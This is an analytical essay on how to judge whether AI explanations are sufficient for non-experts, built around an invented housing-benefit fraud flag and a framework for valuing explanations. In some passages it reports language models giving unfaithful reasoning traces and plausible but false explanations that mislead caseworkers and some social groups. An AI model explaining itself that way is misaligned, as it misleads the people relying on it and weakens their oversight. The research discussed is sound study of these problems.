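# Assessing whether AI explanations are sufficient for non-expert decision makers

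## Explanations, reliance and the people who depend on them

Many AI systems deliver their output with an explanation meant to show why the system produced it. For example, a lender's refusal letter lists the facts that counted against the applicant, and a chatbot sets out the steps behind its answer. Most people who read these explanations have no training in machine learning, and many also know little about the subject. Even so, caseworkers stop payments, patients accept treatments, and applicants decide whether to fight refusals. Researchers who study explanations were slow to take an interest in these readers. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a survey of 100 user studies, note that early work rarely involved users in evaluation, and that users then struggled to use the results.

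An explanation is sufficient when it enables a particular person to make a particular decision well enough, given the consequences of errors. By this definition, no explanation is sufficient in general.

### A flagged claim

The example is invented. A woman receives a monthly housing benefit, and the benefits office runs every claim through a system with four components (a component is one model, tool or data source within a larger system). A document reader extracts figures from her payslips and bank statements. A record matcher looks for the same person in payroll and address registers. A risk model turns the combined data into a score for how likely it is that the office is overpaying her. When the score passes a threshold, a language model writes a paragraph for the caseworker, who must decide whether to stop the payment. This month the paragraph reads:

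> This claim shows a high risk of overpayment, mainly because payroll records list wages from Bellmoor Cleaning that the claimant has not declared. A recent change of address also raised the risk.

The explanation is enough if the caseworker only needs to decide whether to write and ask for a payslip. She knows what to ask about, and a needless letter does little harm. It is not enough for her to decide whether to stop the payment. The woman could lose her home if the payment is stopped wrongly, and the explanation doesn't show how the record matcher linked her to the payroll entry. The matcher may have joined the records of two people with the same name and date of birth.

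The claimant, reading the same words, is better placed. If she has never worked for Bellmoor Cleaning, she knows that and can immediately decide to contest the flag. If the paragraph said only "undeclared wages", without naming the company, it would be insufficient for her too. She also has the most to lose. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) notes that benefit decisions fall on people who depend heavily on a correct decision and have the least means of challenging a wrong one.

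### Kinds of explanation

The office could have explained the flag in several other ways. One is a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for the output. For this claim it would be a ranked list: the undeclared wages raise the score most, the change of address raises it a little, and a long record of punctual paperwork lowers it. The dominant method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), calculates each share by averaging the input's contribution to the prediction over all possible combinations of inputs, and produces a column of numbers. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, point out that nobody can expect a loan applicant to know what a value like +0.135 means.

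A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, without the Bellmoor wages, the score would have stayed under the threshold. According to *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026), such explanations were invented partly to show people what they could change about their situation to get the result they want. A claimant whose record is wrong can instead use one to identify the fact worth disputing.

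The office could also show similar past cases, such as a few earlier claims with undeclared wages from a single employer, and what caseworkers found when they looked into them. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, suggest that examples may help people to "see themselves" in the data. How useful the examples are depends heavily on what counts as similar. Past claims that resemble this one in rent and postcode would not help determine whether this is a case of mistaken identity.

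The Bellmoor paragraph is a written rationale, a prose explanation produced by a language model. The language model played no part in scoring the claim and only translated the risk model's feature attribution into prose. Van den Bulck and colleagues studied this arrangement in credit, employment and education. They gave a language model the applicant's data, the predicted probability and the three inputs with the largest SHAP values, and asked it to write a narrative. A chatbot that justifies its own answer also produces a written rationale, but there is usually no separate attribution to compare it with.

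Fluent explanations may be less informative than they seem. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) measured how much explaining a question-answering model's answer helped a second language model predict the first model's answer to another question about the same passage. Quoting the most influential sentence in a fixed template raised the rate of exact predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. When a language model rewrote the top-ranked evidence as fluent prose, the gain was about 2 points. The predictor in this comparison was a language model, so the finding concerns how much information the text carries, not how easily a person understands it.

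The last item is the reasoning trace, the text a language model produces before its answer. Here it would be the text generated before the paragraph about Bellmoor, and it might include a passage on whether to mention the change of address. A caseworker could easily mistake this trace for the reason behind the flag. It can't be the reason, because the risk model finished scoring the claim before the language model generated any text. Even when a single model both reasons and answers, its trace and answer can diverge. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 models had given the wrong answer that a misleading hint pointed to. The trace and visible answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 19.6% to 94.7%.

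### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output, and plausible if it convinces a reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against treating the two as the same, since an explanation can have one property and lack the other.

*A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (Corrêa de Araújo, de Almeida Maia and Pedrini, 2025) uses the example of a well-known image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. "Snow" faithfully explains the classifier's answers but strikes most people as a bad explanation. It is still useful, because anyone who sees it learns to give the classifier's answers very little weight.

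The reverse, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, is more dangerous. Suppose the change of address had contributed most to the risk model's score, but the language model explained the score by pointing to wages, a more familiar sign of an overpayment. The caseworker would look into the wages, find a payslip, and stop the payment, believing she had checked the system's reasoning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that this combination may be the worst one when an explanation has legal consequences.

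Van den Bulck and colleagues found language models making plausible but false statements about the attributions they were translating. Certain values in applicants' data triggered these errors, and because those values were unevenly spread across social groups, some groups got less faithful explanations than others. Using a more faithful model removed the disparity. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) points out that an explanation of a benefits decision can read well and still misstate the legal conditions for the benefit, and that it is unrealistic to expect applicants to know the rules well enough to notice.

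Readers also have little sense of whether an explanation is faithful to how the AI reached its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed participants AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems and asked whether the accompanying explanation had helped them understand how the AI got there. Participants said yes for 83% of the after-the-fact justifications and 56.5% of the reasoning traces, even though the justifications came from a different model than the one that produced the answers. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports a similar result for flawed traces, with readers' trust mostly tracking whether they agreed with the verdict.

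Specialists can't check an explanation directly either, because the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore test an explanation by checking its predictions. In one of their examples, a language model misdescribed what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 attempts. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" had misled it. When the parameters were renamed "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 attempts. Such evidence is rarely much clearer than this, yet the researchers still regard many of the explanations from their procedure as compelling but probably partly wrong. Different tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can disagree, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open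 validation problem.

Decision makers also need more than a faithful explanation. For the flagged claim, a faithful explanation might be that the risk model responded to the Bellmoor wages. If those wages belong to another woman, that explanation is still true of the system, but the payment should continue.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Reliance is what the caseworker does with the flag. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes it from trust, which is an attitude rather than observable behaviour. A person may follow a system she distrusts because she has no alternative. Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, as when the caseworker stops the payment because of a stranger's wages. Under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right, as when the claimant does have the second job and the caseworker dismisses the flag. The aim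 is to tell good advice from bad and act accordingly. Agreement alone is not evidence of this, because a caseworker who follows every flag from a system that is nearly always right will have a good record without assessing any of the flags.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines the terms more strictly, counting a case as over-reliance only if the person first reached the right answer alone and then gave it up for the AI's wrong one. Applying this definition requires recording the caseworker's view before she sees the flag, because if she would have stopped the payment anyway, her agreement is not evidence of reliance.

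Caseworkers sometimes follow wrong AI suggestions and sometimes fail to follow correct ones. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult questions about food-assistance rules. A control group worked alone, and the rest saw chatbot suggestions whose accuracy the researchers had set in advance. On the questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, the control group got 38% right, and seeing a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. The harm was greatest on easy questions, where accuracy fell by about two-thirds. Caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still got only 65% of the hard questions right, although copying its suggestions would have given them 100%. Caseworkers' impressions of the chatbot's accuracy were almost uncorrelated with its actual accuracy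 (a correlation of 0.04).

These caseworkers advise applicants and do not stop anyone's payments, and the experiment varied the suggestions without comparing kinds of explanation. The experiment therefore gives a sense of how large a problem an explanation would have to solve, but leaves open whether any explanation can solve it.

One alternative to explaining a system is to use a more reliable one. Buijsman discusses several philosophers who argue that people are justified in using a reliable enough procedure, whether or not it is explained. Buijsman replies that when a person makes the decision with a system's help, the system's accuracy is not the accuracy of the decision. In one experiment Buijsman cites, with 181 professional recruiters, those who had an 85% accurate system chose worse and put in less effort than those who had a 75% accurate one.

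One way around this difficulty is worth considering before trying to improve explanations. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays the claims it scores highly and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI help, so no refusal depends on an output that someone has to explain. The invented benefits office has chosen a harder arrangement, because the system's flag and the caseworker's decision concern the same thing.

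### Who the non-experts are and what they need

A non-expert is someone who lacks the knowledge, either of the AI system or of the subject matter, needed to check the output unaided. The caseworker knows the benefit rules but does not know how a record matcher works. An analyst in the office's IT department might understand the matcher without knowing which earnings the rules disregard. Suresh and colleagues criticise placing people on a single scale from novice to expert. They separate knowledge of machine learning from knowledge of the field the data come from, and they also count lived experience as knowledge. The claimant may understand neither the software nor the regulations, but she knows more than anyone about where she has worked.

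The two gaps require different help. A caseworker who can see the payroll entry and how the system matched it can probably work out the rest herself. A person who can't judge the subject matter gains much less from seeing the evidence, because she can't weigh it. Palod and colleagues have some data on this second gap. Participants who said they already knew the answer to a problem judged the AI's answer most accurately with no explanation, at 80%. Those who did not know how to solve it were 46.7% accurate without an explanation and 58.9% accurate with a reasoning trace. Each condition had only 25 people, spread across these levels of familiarity, so the figures are rough.

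A person's purpose in seeking an explanation matters as much as her knowledge. Suresh and colleagues list acting on an output, justifying that action to others and contesting a decision as separate objectives, and the flagged claim involves all three. To decide, the caseworker needs to know how the flag might be wrong and what she could check before acting on it. To contest the decision, the claimant needs something specific to dispute. Buijsman notes that a person can accept all the facts and still object to the reasoning, in which case access to the data and accuracy figures won't give her an argument. If a tribunal asks about the case months later, the office has to justify the decision by showing which records the caseworker relied on and why they warranted a stop under the rules.

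### The order of the assessment

All this makes it unsafe for the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, to read an explanation, find it clear and approve it. An assessment has to go through several steps, and the order matters:

1. Define the decision: who makes it, for what purpose, and what each kind of mistake costs.
2. Settle who has the authority to call the explanation sufficient. The team that built the system is an obvious candidate and may be a bad one.
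3. Check that the explanation is true of the system. This has to come before any trial with users, since a trial may reward a persuasive falsehood.
4. Choose the kind of explanation and assemble it from what each component contributed. For the flagged claim, that includes the record matcher as well as the risk model.
5. Test the explanation with the people who will use it, on cases the system gets wrong as well as cases it gets right.
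6. Apply a pass mark, the result that an explanation must reach to be acceptable. The deployer sets it before the test, while nobody yet knows which figure would be convenient.

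## Defining the decision and how much an explanation could improve it

Before the benefits office judges the Bellmoor paragraph, it has to write down the decision the paragraph should support and work out how much that decision could improve. If even perfect use of the claimant's file would barely change which payments stop, no wording of the paragraph could improve the decision much, and a trial would waste the caseworkers' time.

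Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, set out a method for defining the decision and estimating how much an explanation could improve it. They object that researchers design explanations without naming a decision, then check properties such as fidelity to the model, which may not help anyone. They treat an explanation as additional information, valued by how much it improves the decision. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, share this aim and offer a checklist that begins with a clear goal and an audience. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability*, replies that a "concrete task" stays ambiguous until someone specifies what the person sees, how their answers are scored and how common each outcome is.

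### The parts of a decision

The caseworker has two actions, pay or stop. The claim has two possible states, wrong (the office is overpaying) or right, and she doesn't know which is true when she acts. A utility function scores every combination of action and state. This example uses losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed, because they are easier to follow here. Paying a wrong claim has a loss of 1, stopping a right one has a loss of 3, and the other two combinations have a loss of 0.

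The prior is the probability of each state before she looks at anything specific to this claim. Of every 100 flagged claims, 40 are wrong, so the prior probability that a flagged claim is wrong is 40%. The signals are everything she can see before acting, including the file, the flag and any explanation.

Given the loss from each error, stopping a payment is better only when p, the probability that the claim is wrong, is above 75%. The average loss is p from paying and 3(1 − p) from stopping. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) state the general rule in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*: with accurate probabilities, the best threshold equals the false alarm's share of the combined loss from the two errors, here 3/(3 + 1). They also reviewed 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.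 Accuracy treats both errors as equally bad, so it implies a threshold of 50%. A caseworker who aimed for accuracy would stop payment on a claim that was 60% likely to be wrong, for an average loss of 1.2, compared with 0.6 from paying.

The caseworker needs to know these numbers herself. Hullman points out that user studies often give people one scoring rule, or none, and then grade them by another. A caseworker who believes that nine in ten flagged claims are wrong will stop too many payments, and reading an explanation of one claim may never correct that belief.

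The claimant reads the same paragraph but faces a different decision. She can accept a stop or contest it, and she doesn't know whether a challenge would succeed. She loses far more by accepting a wrongful stop than by filing a challenge that fails, so it makes sense for her to contest even if the challenge is unlikely to succeed. Different decisions also call for different facts. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) gives the example of a man who would move house only if droughts cause fires. He needs to hear about the drought, but for another decision it is better to mention a different cause of the same fire.

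### The baseline and the benchmark

Hullman and colleagues measure everyone against an ideal reasoner. She knows how often each signal goes with each state, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Two scores matter. In the formulas, a is an action, s the state, u the utility function and E an average:

R(∅) = max over a of E[u(a, s)]

R(V) = average over v of { max over a of E[u(a, s) | V = v] }

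The baseline, R(∅), is the best average score from a single fixed action chosen on the prior alone. The benchmark, R(V), is the average score when the reasoner sees a signal V and chooses the best action for each value v, weighted by how often each v occurs. Nobody who sees only V can do better on average. The value of the information is R(V) − R(∅).

For the benefits office, paying all 100 flagged claims costs 40 and stopping them all costs 180, so the baseline is to pay everyone. The flag alone never justifies stopping a payment, because 40% is well short of the 75% required.

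Suppose the complete file divides the claims into two groups. In the first, 36 of the 40 claims are wrong, perhaps because the undeclared wages also appear in the claimant's own bank statements. In the second, only 4 of the 60 are wrong. The ideal reasoner stops the first group and pays the second. The four wrongful stops cost 12 and the four overpayments cost 4, so the lowest total cost achievable with the file is 16.

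Caseworkers who get the flag without an explanation come in between. They can open the file but rarely have time to read all of it. Suppose they stop 30 payments, 25 on wrong claims and 5 on right ones. The 5 wrongful stops cost 15 and the 15 wrong claims they miss cost another 15, for a total of 30.

| Who decides, and on what | Cost per 100 flagged claims |
|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner who knows only that 40% are wrong (baseline) | 40 |
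| Caseworkers with the flag and no explanation | 30 |
| Ideal reasoner with the complete file (benchmark) | 16 |

An explanation could therefore recover at most 14, and only a trial with caseworkers can show how much of that a given explanation recovers.

The list of actions needs as much care as the costs. In the group of 40, one claim in ten is right, so each stop costs 0.3 on average. If the office could write to the claimant, wait for a payslip and settle the matter for less than 0.3, it should do that first. An analyst who considers only "pay" and "stop" would miss this option.

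### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Hullman and colleagues prove a result that looks fatal to the whole enterprise. Take a reasoner who has the inputs X and the model's prediction Ŷ, and give her an explanation Z computed from those two. Her expected performance doesn't change:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The proof relies on a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s and that *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) restates. Signal Q is a garbling of signal P if someone who has only P could produce Q from it, perhaps by rolling dice, without learning anything more about the state. A smudged photocopy, for example, is a garbling of the original. Blackwell showed that Q is a garbling of P exactly when every ideal decision maker does at least as well with P as with Q, whatever her decision problem.

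The inputs X and the prediction Ŷ determine the explanation Z, whatever the true state. Anyone who has X and Ŷ can therefore compute Z, so (X, Ŷ, Z) is a garbling of (X, Ŷ). Anyone who has all three can discard Z, so (X, Ŷ) is also a garbling of (X, Ŷ, Z). By Blackwell's theorem, a garbling is never worth more than the signal it comes from, so (X, Ŷ) and (X, Ŷ, Z) have equal value.

An ideal caseworker with the file and the risk score could have written the Bellmoor paragraph herself. The language model might word it differently each time, but random changes in wording add no information about the case. By the same argument, the risk score adds nothing for her once she has the inputs. Hullman suggests in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that this may be why some authors conclude that such explanations can't be useful.

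The ceiling therefore depends on the task. Replacing a feature attribution with a counterfactual explanation may change how close caseworkers get to 16, but it can't lower the 16. The proof assumes, however, that the reader already has all the information used to compute the explanation. If the paragraph included the record matcher's measure of how well two records agree, and the file did not, even an ideal reasoner might learn something from the paragraph, and the benchmark would have to include that measure.

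### Why a person can still gain

The ideal reasoner has read the whole file and knows what each fact implies. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways in which real people fall short of this. Some people form poor beliefs because the file takes too much effort to digest, and an explanation can make the information already in it easier to take in. Others have sound beliefs but act on them badly, and an explanation may help them judge whether the system is right in a particular case.

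Someone who knows nothing about how the facts relate to the outcome is much harder to help. She cannot assess either the prediction or the explanation, so she can benefit only if the explanation gives her the answer more directly, for example as the probability that the flag is right. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that unless people bring some intuitions about the task, explanations can improve their understanding of how the model behaves, but not of the task itself or of when the model errs. For example, a patient who learns that a prediction relied on an unfamiliar blood marker may be unable to relate it to anything she knows.

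Limited attention can even make less information better than more. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) used data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul to simulate readers who form beliefs about a home from a few of its characteristics. An algorithm that chose up to ten characteristics separately for each home cut the readers' loss by more than half compared with always showing the same ones, and it also did better than showing all 43. Leaving out some facts helps because they mislead a reader who takes them at face value.

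The choice of facts also conveys information, though, which readers may or may not notice. Guo and Spiess distinguish a naive reader, who ignores why she is seeing these particular facts, from a sophisticated one, who also draws conclusions from what is missing. A selection rule that is ideal for sophisticated readers can do arbitrarily badly with naive ones. The opposite risk is that readers infer too much from an omission. At the benefits office, a caseworker might conclude that everything the paragraph leaves out is in order, when the language model had been given only the three largest contributions.

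Extra information can also hurt people who count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats AI advice as independent of what she already knows, although both draw on the same facts. An informative signal never hurts an ideal reasoner, but it can hurt this person, and the danger grows as the advice overlaps more with what she knows.

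The caseworker could easily make this mistake. Suppose that, among claims in general, an undeclared payroll entry multiplies the odds of a wrong claim by five. She knows that 40% of flagged claims are wrong, which is odds of 2 to 3. She multiplies by five, gets 10 to 3, or 77%, and stops the payment. But the system flagged the claim largely because of that entry, so the 40% already includes most of the entry's effect. The Bellmoor paragraph might prevent this error by making clear that the flag and the wages are one piece of evidence, or cause it if she reads the paragraph as a second reason to doubt the claim.

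### Three values of an explanation

Hullman and colleagues give three measures of an explanation's value. They recommend calculating them in order, because a low result on either of the first two makes a user trial hard to justify.

The theoretic value is R(X) − R(∅), the difference between the best use of the inputs and the best fixed action. For the benefits office, it is 40 − 16 = 24. If it were close to zero, the file would contain little useful information for an explanation to highlight.

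The human-complementary value takes into account the decisions people already make without the explanation, written Aᴴ. It equals R(X) − R(Aᴴ), where R(Aᴴ) is the score of an ideal reasoner who sees only those decisions and makes the best use of them. In the example, she would follow the caseworkers, because the claim is wrong 83% of the time when they stop a payment, which is above the threshold, and 21% of the time when they pay. Her cost is therefore 30, the same as theirs, and the human-complementary value is 14.

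The two costs can differ. Suppose caseworkers in an overzealous office stop 56 payments, 36 on wrong claims and 20 on right ones. Their decisions cost 64, more than paying everyone. An ideal reasoner who saw those decisions would notice that only 64% of the stopped claims were wrong and would pay every claim, at a cost of 40. The human-complementary value is 24, although the caseworkers' cost is 48 above the benchmark. The office could recover the other 24 without explanations, by telling its staff how rarely a stop is justified.

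The behavioural value is B − B₀, where B is the average score of real people who get the explanation and B₀ is the average score of those who get everything except the explanation. Measuring it requires an experiment that randomly assigns who gets the explanation. The value can be negative, and it is hard to interpret without the other two figures, because an improvement of 5 would be modest if the largest possible improvement were 14 but excellent if it were 6.

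*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of accounting to judgments of deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available decision-relevant information, and people's own judgments contained about 15%. The judgments of people who had seen the AI's predictions contained only about 30%, so these people left much of the useful information in those predictions unused.

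People sometimes know things that the system's inputs don't contain. Hullman and colleagues test for this by checking whether adding the human decisions to the inputs raises the benchmark. If it does, they use the higher figure. For a claimant who knows she never worked at Bellmoor Cleaning, a benchmark calculated from the file alone would be far too low.

In their medical example, Hullman and colleagues consider a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, one that finds nothing scores 0, and not ordering a biopsy earns a fixed score in between. The inputs are chest X-rays, from which a model predicts heart dysfunction. They estimate that the information in the X-rays, beyond what the human decisions already contained, is worth about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the baseline score. By themselves, the explanations, which included feature attributions and similar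 past cases, added little to those decisions. They could help mainly by getting a doctor to see more in the image.

No doctor in this example actually decided whether to do a biopsy. The researchers inferred disease from blood tests and produced the "human" decisions by applying a rule to radiologists' reports. The example therefore demonstrates the calculation but is weak evidence about biopsies. The 25% also depends on where the scale starts. Adding one point to the score of every outcome would leave the 0.12 unchanged but reduce the percentage to about 8%. The benefits figures are easier to interpret because zero loss means perfect decisions. The file could eliminate 24 of the 40 units of loss, or 60%.

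Calculating how much an explanation could improve a decision before running an experiment can show that the experiment would be futile. Hullman and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people judged the sentiment of product reviews. They found that most of the explanations added almost no information to participants' own judgments, so the disappointing results were foreseeable.

### When nobody is sure of the costs

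Everything above depends on counting a wrongful stop as three times as bad as an overpayment, and reasonable people will dispute that figure. Hullman and colleagues mention doctors who weigh a missed diagnosis differently for younger and older patients.

They propose a worst-case analysis. With two states, any decision problem breaks down into simple ones that each have a single threshold, the belief at which the best action changes. An evaluator can calculate the value of the information at every threshold μ and keep the smallest result:

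robust value = min over μ of [R_μ(X) − R_μ(∅)]

The same approach can compare two signals. If one does at least as well as the other at every threshold, it is the better signal under any utility function, so the choice doesn't depend on the dispute about costs.

However, the worst case over all thresholds is too strict a measure of a single signal. The file sorts claims into two groups, and 90% of the claims in one are wrong, compared with 7% in the other. If someone would stop a payment only when more than 95% certain that the claim is wrong, the file never changes their decision, so it has no value to them. The minimum over all thresholds is therefore zero, even though the file is very useful at a threshold of 75%. This minimum is zero for any signal, because at a threshold of 0% or 100% no evidence can improve on the best fixed action.

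Flores and colleagues address a similar problem in evaluating classifiers by averaging over a plausible range of costs instead of taking the worst case. The benefits office could use either the average or the worst case within such a range. If a wrongful stop is k times as bad as an overpayment, the best use of the file has a cost of 4k + 4, as long as stopping the group of 40 is still worthwhile. The file's value is then 36 − 4k. If the office can agree only that k lies between 2 and 6, the value ranges from 28 down to 12, so the file is worth explaining for any k in that range.

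At k = 9 the value reaches zero. An official who thinks a wrongful eviction is at least that much worse than an overpayment should not stop any payment based on this file, however well someone explains it. She needs better evidence, such as a payslip. Who has the right to choose k is a separate question that this calculation can't answer.

### What the method needs and what it leaves out

To calculate the 40 or the 16, the office has to find out which claims were actually wrong. If it investigates only the payments it stops, it never learns how many of the others it should have stopped. It would have to thoroughly investigate a random sample of flagged claims, including those that look fine. Some decisions have no such fact to find. For example, whether a claimant had good reason to leave a job is a judgement under the rules, and a second official's opinion may be no closer to the truth than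 the first's.

Even when the truth is known, the benchmark is easy to overestimate. Real files contain hundreds of details, and no two are alike, so in a small sample some combination of details will separate right claims from wrong ones perfectly by chance, and the ideal reasoner will seem infallible. Hullman and colleagues therefore group similar cases and accept a grouping only if it performs about equally well on cases that were not used to create it. But if a trial then shows people the original, ungrouped files, they may have more information than the ideal reasoner had, and the benchmark would no longer limit what they can achieve.

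The method also doesn't test whether an explanation is true. Hullman and colleagues argue that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve human understanding. For example, when they reanalysed a study of fake hotel reviews, they found that highlighting random words raised people's accuracy by about 7 percentage points. An explanation with a good behavioural value therefore still needs a separate check that it is true.

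Another objection is that people may be owed reasons even when those reasons change no decision. In a student paper, *AI and the Value of Explanations*, Robinson (2024) argues that explanations usually matter because they help people understand, challenge and improve decisions, but that in some cases, such as end-of-life care, they matter as evidence of respect. In this framework, giving the claimant reasons has zero value by definition if no decision changes as a result. One can accept the framework as a test of usefulness and still think the claimant should have been given reasons.

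Explanations can also reveal that the utility function is wrong. A commenter on Hullman's post imagined a loan officer who learns that a system rejected an applicant because being transgender made her job less secure. The officer might grant the loan for that very reason, and would do worse by the lender's measure of success. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover misspecified decision problems. Until there is one, the office should record when caseworkers disagree with the basis of a flag, because a trial scored with the existing utility function would count some of those disagreements as errors.

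The ability to contest fits only partly into the framework. If a claimant can get a wrongful stop reversed within a week, the stop does less damage, and the office might reasonably set its cost below 3. The office could also treat her choice to accept or contest as a second decision, with its own costs and benchmark. But if the caseworker would have decided the same way without the employer's name, an analysis of the caseworker's decision alone gives the paragraph no credit for including the name, even though the claimant needs it.

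## Who judges explanations for people who decide with AI advice

Somebody had to decide that the benefits office would count a wrongful stop as three times as bad as an overpayment. Somebody also has to decide whether the Bellmoor paragraph is good enough to use. The people who could decide this know different things and have different interests, so the verdict can depend on who judges.

### Four properties to judge

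The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal measurement institute, published its final account of what makes a good AI explanation in September 2021. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, name four principles:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its output, of whatever quality.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipient understands them.
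- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect how the system produced the output, which is roughly what faithfulness means.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough. A bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird.

A well-written explanation can satisfy the first two principles even if it is false. The Bellmoor paragraph satisfies the first and, for most caseworkers, probably the second. Nobody can tell from reading it whether it satisfies the third. It doesn't address the fourth, because it doesn't indicate whether the record matcher had enough information to link the claimant to the payroll entry.

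Whether an explanation is meaningful depends on its audience. Phillips and colleagues mention prior knowledge, role and psychological differences between people, and add that a person's needs change as she gains experience with a task. An explanation that suits a caseworker in her first month may tell her too little a year later, so its approval can go out of date even if the software stays the same. The purpose of an explanation also matters, since "Tornado Warning" is a sufficient reason to take shelter but doesn't tell a meteorologist why the alert went out.

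NIST does not say who should judge explanations, and it cannot require anyone to follow its four principles. The principles do not cover how people use a system after deployment. An explanation could satisfy all four without improving decisions about payments.

### Omissions that a reader can't see

Accuracy and meaningfulness often conflict. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscience professor who describes a finding in full technical detail to a colleague, more simply to a student, and differently again to her parents. The simpler version leaves out details that only an expert could follow.

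The main difficulty in letting non-experts judge explanations is that a reader can't notice an omission without some idea of what a complete explanation would contain. A caseworker who doesn't know that a separate component matched the wages to a person has no reason to ask how it made the match. The explanation names an employer and a second, smaller factor, so it seems complete. The caseworker could study it for an hour without noticing that it omits the strength of the match, which the engineer who built the matcher would look for immediately.

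It makes sense to let a non-expert decision maker reject an explanation but not approve one alone. If she can't work out what to do with the explanation, it is insufficient for her, even if an expert disagrees. Her finding it clear and complete is only weak evidence that it is sufficient, partly because people tend to overrate how well they have understood an explanation.

A list of required contents would help. If someone who knows the matcher requires every explanation to state which details matched and which were unavailable, the caseworker can see when that information is missing, even if she doesn't know how matching works.

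### The candidates

The **user** knows the work, including what she can realistically check before the next file arrives. A clear explanation saves her time and gives her something to point to if a stop turns out to be wrong, even if the explanation was poor. The best argument for giving her the last word is that whether an explanation is sufficient depends on the decision she has to make. But she can't see what an explanation leaves out, and she may not judge the output well either. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the economics researcher Johannes Walter complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea". He says that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is often unclear how a model reached its result.

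The claimant also uses the explanation when she decides whether to contest the decision, and she has the strongest motive to find fault with it. But she sees only the explanation of her own claim, so she can't tell whether the same wording misleads other people.

The **developer** knows what the components do, how they fail and what the explanation leaves out. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that health-care provider groups are lobbying the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The providers have an interest in this change because it would shift responsibility away from doctors and hospitals, but they are right that developers know the most about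 the devices.

The developer also wants to sell the system and may want to keep its workings secret. Phillips and colleagues warn that explanations can expose proprietary details, especially when someone combines several of them, so a developer has a reason to give little detail. It also has a reason to prefer a low estimate of the harm of a wrongful stop, because a lower estimate makes the system appear more valuable. If different suppliers built the components, there may be no developer who knows the whole system.

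The **deployer**, here the benefits office, knows its caseload and staff, and it can investigate which flags were wrong. It can also change the procedure around an explanation, such as by requiring a letter before a payment is stopped. The best argument for making it the judge is that it is responsible for the decisions, so it should also be responsible for the information behind them. But the office saves money when it stops a payment, and an official who chose the system may not want to find that its explanations are inadequate. Oversight can also be mostly paperwork. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes organisations that have to document human oversight and assume that an organisational chart is enough.

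A **professional body**, such as a medical college, knows what evidence a careful practitioner would want before acting. It can set one standard across many employers, and a junior employee who refuses to act on a poor explanation is in a stronger position if her profession backs her. But it also protects its members' status and may want to limit their liability, and it rarely has access to a particular product's inner workings. The larger problem is that patients and benefit claimants have no professional body, and many caseworkers don't either.

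A **regulator or outside assessor** can compare many systems and may be able to demand documents that a customer never sees. Neither depends on sales of the system, but an assessor paid by the developer has a reason to please it, and a regulator may face political pressure to approve products quickly.

Outside evaluators can find problems with an explanation that its users can't. *Evaluating Explainability*, a study by FDA researchers (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), proposes a standard report card for explanations in medical AI. The card describes the intended audience, the task and the known failures, and it scores the explanation on four criteria: whether it stays stable when the input changes slightly, matches what an expert would point to, reflects the model's internal workings, and helps people do the task. The researchers used synthetic mammograms to apply the first three criteria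 to heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced a model. When they varied the radiation dose or rotated the image, the heatmaps shifted noticeably while the model's accuracy stayed stable, which a radiologist looking at a single heatmap could not have discovered.

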